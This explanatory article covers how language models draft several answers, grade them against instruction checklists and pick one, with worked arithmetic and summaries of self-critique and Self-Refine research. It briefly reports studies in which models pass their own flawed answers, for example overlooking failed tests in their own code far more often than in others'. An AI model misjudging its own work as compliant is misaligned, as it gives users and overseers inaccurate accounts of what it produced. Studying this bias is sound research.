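# Self-critique and selection: how a language model grades several of its own answers against the instructions and picks one

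## How a model drafts several answers, grades them and picks one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the more likely continuations. The same prompt therefore gives a different answer on each run, and one answer may keep to a word limit that another exceeds. In self-critique and selection, the model writes several answers to one prompt, checks each against the prompt's instructions, and returns the one that breaks the fewest. This doesn't change the model, and all the extra computation happens while it is answering. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "test-time scaling" for methods that use extra computation to answer a question in this way, typically with no lasting change to the model.

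The method appeals largely because checking a notice against a word limit looks easier than writing a good notice. But the same model does both. If it lost track of the limit while writing, it may lose track again while counting, and then the extra answers help very little. The method's value therefore depends on how reliably a model detects its own violations.

### The procedure, with an example

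A pottery studio, for example, asks a language model to write a notice telling customers that Saturday's class is cancelled. The prompt contains four constraints, each a single requirement that an answer can satisfy or violate. The notice must be under 60 words, give the date by which refunds will arrive, contain no exclamation marks, and sound friendly.

The studio's software sends the prompt three times and gets back three candidates, which are complete answers to the same prompt:

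> A. Hello everyone. We are very sorry, but we have had to cancel this Saturday's pottery class because our kiln needs an urgent repair. You do not need to do anything. We will return your full payment to the card you used, and it should reach you by 14 June. Thank you for your patience, and we hope to see you at the wheel again soon.

> B. Hello everyone. Our kiln has broken, so we are sorry to say there is no pottery class this Saturday. Your refund will reach you by 14 June. We look forward to seeing you at the next one.

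> C. Hello potters. The kiln has broken, so Saturday's class is off. We will refund you soon, and we can't wait to see you back at the wheel.

Next, the model turns the prompt's constraints into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A person or a second model could write the checklist instead. For this prompt, writing it is mostly copying, but the step still matters because a requirement left off the checklist cannot affect the choice.

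Next, a grader reads each candidate and judges it. The grader is a model call, and in self-grading the call goes to the same model that wrote the candidate. It produces a critique, a written account of which constraints the candidate satisfies or violates and why, and gives a verdict on each constraint. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses one prompt that shows the grader a conversation and a single checklist item and allows only true or false as a reply. Another prompt presents the whole checklist and asks for a list of verdicts. The paper's prompt for grading medical advice also requires an explanation before the verdict. Because a model writes from left to right, the explanation can shape the verdict only if it comes first.

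In the example the grader makes a single mistake.

| Checklist question | A (65 words) | B (37 words) | C (27 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the notice under 60 words? | No, but the grader answers yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a date by which refunds arrive? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it free of exclamation marks? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the tone friendly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| True score | 3/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |
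| Grader's score | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

The grader's error on A's length is a false pass, meaning a verdict that a candidate satisfies a constraint when it doesn't. B would have won outright, but the error creates a tie between A and B, so the tie-breaking rule decides. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives ties to the earlier candidate where its protocols choose by vote or by test results. Under that rule, one wrong verdict out of twelve makes the studio send out A instead of B, which satisfies every constraint.

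The scores in the table are shares of constraints satisfied, which is the simplest way to turn verdicts into a number. This works less well when every candidate violates a constraint. If we take B out of the pool and correct the grader's mistake, A fails on length, C fails on the date, and the two tie at three out of four. The studio presumably minds a missing refund date more than six surplus words, so it could use a weighted share. If the date counts three times as much as each other item, A scores 5/6 and C scores 3/6. An all-or-nothing score suits a user for whom any violation makes the answer useless, but it gives both candidates zero, so the grader can't use it to choose between them. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) raises the same difficulty about single scores in general, since a candidate may be partly right and partly wrong.

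A grader can also work without a checklist. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then judge them. In one version, it marked each proof correct or incorrect and picked any that passed. In another, it scored them from 0 to 7, and in others it compared them in a tournament. Ranking the proofs in a Swiss-style tournament worked well, improving accuracy by 17% on 134 problems. Proofs are very different from pottery notices, but the experiment suggests that the method of grading can affect the result, as well as the choice of grader.

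The last step is to return the chosen answer unchanged. The selector prompt in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) instructs the model not to rewrite or merge candidates and to reply with only a candidate's number. A system also needs a fallback for when the grader returns no usable choice, such as keeping the first non-empty candidate.

Drafting, grading and picking can all run as separate calls to the model. Writing three candidates takes three calls. Grading them against a four-item checklist takes twelve more if each item gets its own call, or three if the grader reads the whole list at once. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number further by putting several candidates into one grading call.

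A model can also draft, grade and pick within a single response. A prompt in *Thinking LLMs* (2024) has the model write private thoughts that include a draft and an evaluation of it, then the final answer after a marker, so that the user sees only the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) uses a prompt that supplies an existing candidate and the reasoning behind it. The model reflects on every constraint, states whether the candidate satisfies them all, and then either repeats it word for word or revises it. Both prompts deal with one draft, but they could easily be reworded to ask for three. A single response takes less compute than separate samples, but the model writes its second draft with the first in view, so the drafts are probably more alike than separate samples would be.

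### How often graders miss a violation

Counting false passes requires constraints that can be checked objectively. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. It measures both the share of prompts for which an answer satisfies every constraint and the share of individual constraints satisfied.

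The labels vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues call the first measure "prompt-level" and the second "inst-level". OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the first and 83.6% on the second in late 2023. Among the studio's four constraints, a program could easily check the word count and the exclamation marks, but a reader has to judge the friendly tone.

Pombal and colleagues used IFEval to test models as graders. Twelve models answered the prompts and then judged every model's answers, including their own, and the researchers compared each verdict with that of IFEval's checking program. The graders were right for between 81% and 91% of constraints, which is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4's answers in 2023 satisfied 83.6% of constraints, so a grader that passed everything would have been right 83.6% of the time on them, with a false-pass rate of 100%. The measure that matters for selection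 is the grader's accuracy on violations alone.

To test whether models favour their own answers, the researchers divided each model's false-pass rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models. On IFEval the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. The favouritism was much stronger on a set of programming problems, where GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failed test in its own code as in an unrelated model's.

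When a model chooses among its own drafts, favouritism toward its own work gives no draft an advantage over the others. The harm comes from passing drafts that should fail, because scores then bunch at the top and more drafts tie. Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared answers from different models. When a grader overrated an answer of its own that should have lost, the result was a tie in 88% to 98% of cases and an outright win in the rest. Their comparisons didn't involve several drafts from one model, but a short checklist produces coarse scores in either setting, so the rule for handling ties probably matters.

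### Choosing and rewriting

Best-of-n means sampling n candidates, scoring them by any method and returning the highest scorer unchanged. The studio's procedure is best-of-3 and scores the candidates using written critiques. Other systems score candidates with a separately trained model or, when the candidates are programs, by running them on tests.

In self-refinement, the model criticises its draft and then rewrites it, once or repeatedly. Rewriting can produce an answer that is not in the pool, which selection cannot do. If all three notices had left out the refund date, careful grading could not have supplied it, but a rewrite could have. Given the critique that A is too long, the model could drop the closing sentence and reach a compliant 49 words. But it could also drop the sentence with the refund date, and rewriting can spoil a good draft in the same way.

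Yang and colleagues, whose SELF-POT benchmark compares the two approaches, give a formula for each. They describe both as elementary accounting, useful for locating where an opportunity is lost. For selection:

final accuracy = coverage × conversion

Coverage is the probability that at least one candidate in the pool is good (for one draw of N candidates, many papers call it pass@N). Conversion is the probability that the system returns a good candidate, given that the pool holds one. The formula holds because the system must return something from the pool. For revision:

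change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

Rewriting raises accuracy only when p is below r/(r + d), where p is the accuracy of the initial drafts, r is the share of bad drafts that rewriting fixes, and d is the share of good drafts that it spoils.

### The numbers for selection

Suppose each candidate complies with the whole prompt with probability 0.6, and the grader passes 90% of compliant candidates and 30% of non-compliant ones. The system returns a random candidate from those that pass, or any candidate if none pass.

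A candidate complies and passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. It breaks a constraint and still passes with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. So 66% of candidates pass, and 81.8% of those comply (0.54/0.66).

With four candidates, coverage, the chance that at least one complies, is 1 − 0.4⁴ = 97.4%. The grader rejects all four with probability 0.34⁴ = 1.3%, and the system then returns a rejected candidate, which complies 17.6% of the time (0.06/0.34). Otherwise it returns an accepted candidate, which complies 81.8% of the time. Final accuracy is 0.987 × 81.8% + 0.013 × 17.6%, or about 81.0%. Dividing this by coverage gives a conversion of 83.1%.

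| Candidates | Coverage | Conversion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 97.4% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |

Adding a second candidate raises accuracy by 14 points, but going from four to eight adds less than one point. Accuracy can't exceed 81.8% with any number of candidates, because the system picks at random from those that pass, and 18.2% of those are bad. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact success rate with n candidates as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ), where a is the probability that a candidate both complies and passes, and s is the probability that it passes. This rate approaches a/s as n grows. In Iyengar's version, the system returns nothing when no candidate passes, and this counts as a failure, so the success rate with four candidates is 80.7%.

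False passes lower the ceiling much more than false rejections do here. Passing every compliant candidate, instead of 90% of them, would raise the ceiling only from 81.8% to 83.3%, while cutting false passes from 30% to 10% would raise it to 93.1%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about computer code, where a system can keep generating programs until one passes its tests. Wrongly rejecting a program does little harm, since another sample may pass, but accepting faulty programs limits the results however much computation is used. When they also included a penalty for returning faulty code, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

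Those pass rates apply to whole candidates and depend on the length of the checklist. If a grader correctly accepts a satisfied constraint 97.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully compliant answer to a four-constraint prompt 90% of the time (0.974⁴). With ten constraints, it will pass one 77% of the time. Requiring an answer to pass every check therefore rejects a larger share of good answers as the number of constraints grows.

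Scoring candidates, rather than only accepting or rejecting them, changes the highest accuracy the system can reach. If the system returns the candidate with the top score, that limit is the share of good answers among top-scoring candidates, which Iyengar shows can be higher or lower than the share among all candidates that pass. On mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, choosing the candidate with the highest score from a combination of graders reached 86% to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judging. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same scores reached only about 43%, less than a single accept-or-reject judgment.

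Real pools of samples show the gap between coverage and final accuracy. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested three ways of selecting among samples, and all three levelled off by around 100 samples while coverage kept rising past 95%. Iyengar gives a starker example from competition mathematics, in which majority voting among answers from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct stalls near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. Neither result concerns written instructions, and the rates for a checklist grader will differ, but the arithmetic that produces a plateau is the same.

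### The numbers for revision

If revising fixes 30% of the drafts that break the instructions and spoils 10% of those that follow them, it improves compliance only when fewer than 75% of drafts already comply (0.3/(0.3 + 0.1)). A model whose drafts comply 60% of the time gains 6 percentage points from revising, while one whose drafts comply 90% of the time loses 6 because it has fewer bad drafts to fix and more good ones to spoil.

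If the system rewrites only the drafts that its grader rejects, any bad draft that the grader passes stays bad, so r cannot exceed the share of bad drafts that the grader catches. For example, suppose the grader is the same as before and a rewrite is no better than a fresh draft, which complies 60% of the time. The grader catches 70% of bad drafts and the rewrite fixes 60% of those, so r = 0.42. It wrongly rejects 10% of good drafts and the rewrite spoils 40% of those, so d = 0.04. The gain is 0.4 × 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.04 = 14.4 points, for a final accuracy of 74.4%.

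Choosing between two candidates gives the same figure, because when two drafts are interchangeable, keeping the first if it passes and otherwise taking the second succeeds as often as picking at random between those that pass. So revision beats selection between two candidates only if the critique makes the rewrite better than another sample would have been. The sequential version does write fewer drafts on average, since it needs a second only 34% of the time.

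### When the errors are not independent

These figures assume that every prompt is equally hard, that the candidates are independent draws, and that the grader's verdict on one candidate does not affect its verdict on the next. Iyengar states the weaker assumption behind the exact formula, which is that candidates are independent once the task is fixed. The formula allows difficulty and the grader's error rates to vary from task to task, and that variation matters a good deal.

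Uneven difficulty across prompts can undo much of the gain. If 95% of candidates comply on the easy half of the prompts and 25% on the hard half, the average is still 60%. But with the same grader error rates, coverage with four candidates drops from 97.4% to 84.2%, and final accuracy from 81.0% to 72.1%. Iyengar measured a larger effect on competition mathematics, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem 27% of the time on average. Ten tries would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

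Selection does not help on prompts with a constraint the grader cannot judge. If the grader passes every violation and mistakenly rejects 10% of compliant answers, 0.54/0.94 = 57.4% of the passed candidates comply. That is slightly worse than the 60% expected from returning the first draft ungraded, and more candidates will not improve it. The average over many prompts need not fall. If the grader has this problem on 30% of prompts and catches every violation on the rest, its overall false-pass rate is still 30%, and accuracy with four candidates is 84.5%, higher than before. But the failures are now concentrated in the prompts where extra sampling does not help, so a user who mostly writes such prompts gets little benefit from the extra computation.

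Repeating the grading helps only if the errors differ from one grading to the next. Iyengar compared eight language-model judges on MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one randomly chosen judgment with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same change raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

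Self-grading seems especially prone to error, since a model that misreads a constraint while writing may well misread it the same way while grading. A grader from another developer should help, though perhaps not completely. Pombal and colleagues compared the verdicts of five judges from different model families on a small set of IFEval constraints that all twelve models had violated. The judges agreed well beyond chance. Since the correct verdict was always "fail", that agreement had to come from the judges wrongly passing the same violations.

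## OpenAI's 2022 test of written critiques against more sampling

In an early OpenAI experiment, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) measured how well a model finds faults in its own writing and whether its written critiques help more than extra samples. Their paper, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, is mainly about helping people supervise AI systems. A person who misses the flaws in a model's answers will reward answers that merely look good, and the researchers hoped that critiques from an equally capable model would expose those flaws. The comparison with sampling is a small part of the paper.

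### The task and the training

The models wrote topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia entries and web articles, and each summary was at most a paragraph long. In one example, a summary described the setting of a story about a quiet king as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, and the rewrite placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

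Each critique in this experiment covers one flaw, whereas the pottery studio's grader worked through a checklist. Most of the flaws were omissions of relevant information, similar to the missing refund date. But no program could check for them, so the results depend on human judgment.

OpenAI's contractors wrote summaries, criticised the model's summaries, rewrote them, and judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers then trained language models to imitate this work. For topic-based summaries, the training data included about 15,000 critiques, 31,000 judgments of whether a summary had any flaw, and 42,000 judgments of whether a critique was helpful. Each model learned every task so that any knowledge it used in one would in principle be available in the others.

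Two of these tasks produce a score without a written explanation. In one, the model answers yes or no to whether a summary has flaws, and the researchers divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the result the critiqueability score, though "flaw score" would be plainer. The helpfulness score is calculated the same way, using the model's answer to whether a critique is valid and helpful.

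### Critiques as help for human readers

The researchers asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight critiques from the model. Contractors who worked alone found a flaw in 54% of the summaries that the model had written, and gave those summaries an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Contractors who saw the critiques found a flaw in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Overall, the assisted contractors found about 50% more flaws, though most of the extra flaws were minor, and they took about as long as those who worked alone.

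The contractors might have accepted false critiques, so the researchers also used summaries that other contractors had deliberately made misleading. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted readers' critiques valid, slightly below the 73% for unassisted readers. The model's critiques therefore helped readers find real flaws, though critiques written by people were substantially more helpful.

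*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model trained on human ratings of critiques, not only on examples to imitate. For naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

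A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to selection. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had to pick the one that passed. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled many solutions to find one that passed, but used only one critique of each solution. A critique that helps a reader find a planted bug may be little use for choosing between two plausible candidates.

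### Rewriting with and without a critique

Saunders and colleagues tested two kinds of self-refinement. In direct refinement, the model sees its summary and writes a better one. In conditional refinement, it also sees a critique of the summary and revises the summary to address it. Comparing the two shows how much the critique adds, since a model may be able to improve a draft without one.

The researchers also applied best-of-n to the critiques. The model wrote several critiques of a summary, and the system used the one with the highest helpfulness score for the rewrite. For direct refinement, the model wrote several new versions, and the system kept the one with the lowest flaw score.

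The model had to attempt a rewrite even when its first summary was good. In the main comparison, the system therefore returned the rewrite only if it had a better flaw score than the original. This lowers the revision formula's *d*, the share of good drafts that rewriting spoils.

Contractors then compared the refined summaries with the originals. Conditional refinement appeared to beat direct refinement, but only when the system had chosen the critique from several. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further, although the results were noisy. Large models improved their summaries with either kind of refinement, while small models gained little or nothing. When the researchers removed the option of keeping the original, the small models were exceptionally bad at rewriting from critiques, probably because following a bad critique makes a summary worse.

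Writing and scoring eight critiques takes extra computation, which could have gone into more summaries instead. The researchers therefore compared three ways of using a roughly similar amount:

| Method | What the model writes | What the system selects | Result for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional refinement | One summary, eight critiques, one rewrite | The critique with the highest helpfulness score | Better than the original summary |
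| Best-of-8 | Eight separate summaries | The summary with the lowest flaw score | About as good as conditional refinement |
| Best-of-8 direct refinement | One summary, eight rewrites of it | The rewrite with the lowest flaw score | Possibly better than conditional refinement |

OpenAI's 2022 announcement, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, reported that models improved their summaries more with good critiques than with poor ones or none. This advantage holds when direct refinement, which revises a summary without a critique, gets one attempt, but it disappears and may reverse when direct refinement gets eight attempts.

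The tie between conditional refinement and best-of-8 mildly surprised the researchers. They had some reason to expect more from sampling, because a fresh summary can avoid the problems that a rewrite inherits from a poor first draft. They speculated that, with enough compute, a mixture of sampling and repeated rewriting would work best. Self-Refine, a method from the following year, relies on repeated rewriting.

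None of the three methods uses a written critique to choose between summaries. The methods in the second and third rows choose by flaw score, and the one in the first row uses the critique only to guide the rewrite. So the table shows that critiques were not clearly worth the extra compute as instructions for rewriting, but it doesn't show how well they work for selection.

### Scoring a flaw without naming it

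The paper's measurements of what it calls the generator-discriminator-critique gap do test selection by critique. They compare how well a model writes answers, tells good answers from bad ones, and explains what is wrong with the bad ones. To put all three abilities on one scale, the researchers measured each by the quality of the answers it led to:

- **Generation:** the model writes one answer, and the system returns it.
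- **Discrimination:** the model writes two answers, and the system returns the one with the lower flaw score.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and one critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the system returns the answer with the less serious flaw.

An answer's quality can be measured by how often it beats a single sample from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. Generation then scores 50% by definition, and perfect selection from two answers scores at most 75%. If discrimination scored 60% and critique 56%, the gap would be 4 percentage points.

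The critique measure is close to self-critique and selection, except that a person checks the critiques. Both critique and discrimination beat returning a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. But on summaries, the flaw score chose better than the critiques did. The gap was about the same for small and large models, because larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own work but also got better at discrimination.

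The researchers also measured the gap on artificial tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. The task most like instruction following is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause holds. For example, one clause might hold if g is false, f is true, or a is true. An answer that sets g to true and both f and a to false violates that clause, and a correct critique has to name it. On this task too, the models were better at scoring an answer as wrong than at naming a violated clause.

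On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, the critiques did better than the flaw score. This may be partly due to the method of measurement, since the person or program checking a critique discards wrong guesses about flaws, while the flaw score gets no such check. Because this favors critiques, the gap on summaries and 3-SAT may be larger than it looks. The gap may have narrowed as models grew on most of the artificial tasks, but on the reading questions the trend went the other way. The researchers found no clear sign that scale would close the gap in general.

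A flaw score can be correct even when it isn't based on a specific flaw that a critique could name. In the paper's example, a model recognises a particular contractor's writing style and has learned that this contractor's summaries often have flaws. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but struggle to explain how. A score can probably also combine weak evidence of several flaws, whereas each critique in this experiment was limited to one.

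### Choosing by critique without a person

For fully automatic selection, the model must judge its own critiques. The researchers tested this by replacing the human verdict with the helpfulness score and returning the answer whose critique scored lower. On summaries, this worked about as well as using a person, but taking the best of eight critiques instead of a single one did not clearly help.

OpenAI then gave its largest model pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading. When the choice between them was based on the helpfulness score of the best critique, accuracy rose as the model wrote more critiques, then levelled off. At every number of critiques tested, this was less accurate than choosing by the flaw score, a single yes-or-no probability that takes much less compute.

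One problem is that a helpful critique can concern a trivial flaw. The model wrote five critiques of a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". The best had a helpfulness score of 0.73. A critique that identified a factual error about a Navy hospital ship in another summary scored only slightly higher, at 0.78. The researchers expected a score trained on severity to work better. Weighting the items in a checklist solves the same problem.

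Later work still finds this gap, but the evidence is mixed. McAleese and colleagues found that critics caught about 54% of planted bugs in the cases where their best discriminator was most confidently wrong, so a critique can also identify flaws that a score misses. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Align* that newer models still often choose the better of two answers for the wrong reason, though stronger models generally do so less. In tests for *MMPCBench* (2026), which covers flawed prompts containing images, the final responses of five reasoning models omitted 46% of the flaws the models had identified while reasoning.

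These results are a reason not to choose a candidate by its written critique alone. A system that reads only the critique will miss any violation that raises the model's flaw score but isn't mentioned in the text. Where the model's probabilities are available, the system could rank candidates by them, or at least use them to break ties in the checklist score. The critiques would still be useful for showing a person what is wrong or guiding a rewrite.

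A checklist should make grading easier than it was in 2022. Saunders and colleagues' models had to find a flaw anywhere in a summary, or one violated clause among many, while a grader with a checklist can check each constraint in turn. Their experiment didn't test checklists. It also used models trained only by imitation, and contractors whose comparisons agreed about 75% of the time, so the gap measured in 2022 is a poor guide to the gap in a current model.

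## Self-Refine: one draft, criticised and rewritten

Saunders and colleagues trained their models to write critiques. A year later, in *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used prompts alone to get both critiques and rewrites from existing models. Their method revises a single draft and doesn't compare separate samples. Researchers still use it as a baseline in 2026, so it is the obvious method to compare with drafting several answers and choosing one.

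### The loop

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts. The first prompt asks for a draft, the second asks for feedback on it, and the third asks for a rewrite that follows the feedback. The rewrite then goes back to the second prompt. If M is the model, yₜ is draft number t and fₜ is the feedback on it, the three steps are:

y₀ = M(drafting prompt, task)

fₜ = M(feedback prompt, task, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, task, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

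The feedback call receives only the latest draft, while the rewriting call receives every draft so far with its feedback, which should help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in these experiments, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score.

All three prompts include worked examples. Those in the feedback prompt show the model how to write feedback that is "actionable" and "specific". Actionable feedback proposes a change that would probably improve the draft, and specific feedback identifies the words or lines to change. In one of the paper's examples, the draft program adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback identifies the loop as the cause of the slowness, which is specific, and recommends the formula n(n + 1)/2, which is actionable. The rewrite uses the formula. For the pottery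 studio's notice, "cut the closing sentence to get under 60 words" would be both actionable and specific, while "improve the length" would be neither.

The loop normally returns its last draft, even if an earlier one was better. This was a problem when the task was to invent an acronym for a title, because improving one quality often made another worse. In one run, the model scored four successive acronyms 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second, TACC-SIM, was easy to pronounce, but the third, TACCSF, was not. For this task the researchers had the system return the highest-scoring draft, so Self-Refine already includes some self-grading and selection.

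### Results on seven tasks

Madaan and colleagues compared first drafts with final outputs for three OpenAI models. All the figures below are percentages.

| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained generation | Required words covered | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Mathematics | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |
| Code optimisation | Programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
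| Code readability | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Sentiment reversal | Judge's preference | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Dialogue | Judge's preference | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Acronyms | Judge's preference | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of about 20 points, but that average combines very different measures. In the last three rows, a language model compared the first draft with the final output, and the two numbers show how often it chose each. GPT-4's dialogue result means that the judge chose the refined reply about three times as often as the original, not that the share of good replies tripled. The refined replies were generally more elaborate, which may have made the judge more likely to choose them.

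Constrained generation is the closest of the seven tasks to following written instructions. The model receives a list of 20 to 30 words and should use them all in a sentence. The feedback prompt asks which words are missing and whether the sentence makes sense, much like a checklist with one item per word. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made large gains on this task, while GPT-3.5's gain was too small to be statistically significant. The Self-Refine paper suggests that a long list gives the model many chances to miss something at first and add it later. Missing words are also unusually easy to spot. The paper on DeCRIM, a method that checks an answer against each instruction separately, later tested Self-Refine on prompts with more varied constraints.

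Scores barely changed on grade-school math word problems. ChatGPT found no fault with 94% of its answers, though 25.2% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every answer it criticised was wrong, it passed at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

The researchers also tried telling the system which answers were wrong, so that it rewrote only those. GPT-3.5 then reached 68.9% and ChatGPT 76.2%. Since the system could no longer spoil a correct answer, all of the improvement came from repairing wrong ones. GPT-3.5 repaired about 13% of its wrong answers and ChatGPT about 6%. The models usually failed to fix an error even when the system knew it was there, so noticing errors was only part of the difficulty.

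A bad first draft can also hold back a better model that revises it. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, couldn't run the loop and often repeated its draft or wrote an invented conversation instead. When ChatGPT took over the feedback and rewriting, the score on mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. But ChatGPT solved 74.8% of the problems when it started from scratch, so discarding Vicuna's drafts would have worked much better than revising them.

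### How much the feedback contributes

Madaan and colleagues tested whether specific feedback mattered by replacing it with generic advice, such as a request to make the code more efficient, or by removing it and having the model rewrite anyway. On code optimisation, ChatGPT scored 23.9% with its first draft, 24.8% after rewriting without feedback, 26.0% with generic feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. Generic feedback was therefore enough for more than half of the gain. Specific feedback mattered more on sentiment reversal, where the model turns a positive review into a negative one or the reverse. The score there fell from 43.2% with specific feedback to 31.2% with generic feedback and to zero with none.

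The researchers also read 70 examples from the code and mathematics tasks, half of them failures. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% of the failures came from a bad rewrite after good feedback. But a third of the successes had feedback that was partly wrong, so the model can sometimes rewrite well despite a poor critique. Selection has no rewriting step that could make up for a wrong verdict, which goes directly into a candidate's score.

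Most of the improvement came in the first round. Averaged over the three models, the constrained-generation score rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round, 46.7% after two and 49.7% after three. Each later round added roughly half as much as the one before. On code optimisation, the first round added 5 points and each of the next two added less than 1.

### One refined answer against four samples

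Human judges preferred Self-Refine's refined answer to all four answers that ChatGPT wrote separately without feedback. The researchers made this comparison to test whether Self-Refine improves on a first draft only because it makes more attempts.

This test is demanding in that a refined answer that beats all four samples also beats the one a perfect selector would have picked, at least according to the same judge. If refinement did nothing and the judge chose at random among five equally good answers, the refined one would win only a fifth of the time. The result is therefore evidence that rewriting can produce an answer better than any in a small pool of samples.

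However, the comparison is uneven, because four samples take four calls to the model, while a draft followed by three rounds of feedback and rewriting takes seven. It also measures overall preference, so a more elaborate answer might be preferred even if it breaks a length limit. The researchers judged the answers themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one.

The paper also compares Self-Refine with sampling on code optimisation, where the gap is small. GPT-4 with Self-Refine sped up 36.0% of programs. An earlier method that gave a model a few worked examples reached 35.2% with the best of 16 samples and 38.3% with the best of 32. Self-Refine used far fewer drafts, but these results come from different systems, so they are weak evidence about which approach is better for a given model.

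Comparing refined answers to plain samples can also be unfair, because the feedback prompt may contain requirements that are missing from the drafting prompt used to generate the samples.

### Instructions missing from the first prompt

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that Self-Refine's drafting prompt for constrained generation never clearly told the model to use every word on the list. The prompt gave ten examples of word lists and sentences, then a new list. In one case ChatGPT wrote a sentence using only 16 of the 30 words. The feedback prompt then asked which words were missing, which implied for the first time that the sentence should have included them all.

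Huang and colleagues reran the task with a June 2023 version of ChatGPT, first with the original prompts and then with their own drafting prompt, which asked for "a reasonable paragraph that includes *ALL* of the above concepts". They applied Self-Refine's feedback and rewriting prompts to those new drafts.

| Drafting prompt | First draft (1 call) | After Self-Refine (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0% | 67.0% |
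| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Fuller prompt | 81.8% | 75.1% |

With the fuller prompt, a single call beat every refined result, and refinement made the answers worse.

The pottery studio could make the same mistake. Suppose it asks for a friendly notice without mentioning the 60-word limit, then asks the model whether the draft is under 60 words. The model answers no and writes a shorter notice. The first draft had not broken any instruction in its prompt, so the improvement came from adding the limit, which the studio could have stated at the start. A fair test of self-critique needs a drafting prompt that contains everything on the checklist.

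Besides adding the missing instruction, though, the rerun asked for a paragraph instead of a sentence, which gave the model much more room for 30 words, and dropped the ten single-sentence examples from the drafting prompt. Together these changes could account for a good part of the jump from 53.0% to 81.8%. They might also explain why refinement then lowered the score, since the rewriting prompt still used short sentences as examples and may have encouraged the model to condense its paragraphs. The experiment shows that a better first prompt can help more than six extra calls, but it is weaker evidence that critique does harm once the first prompt is complete.

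### When a model finds faults that aren't there

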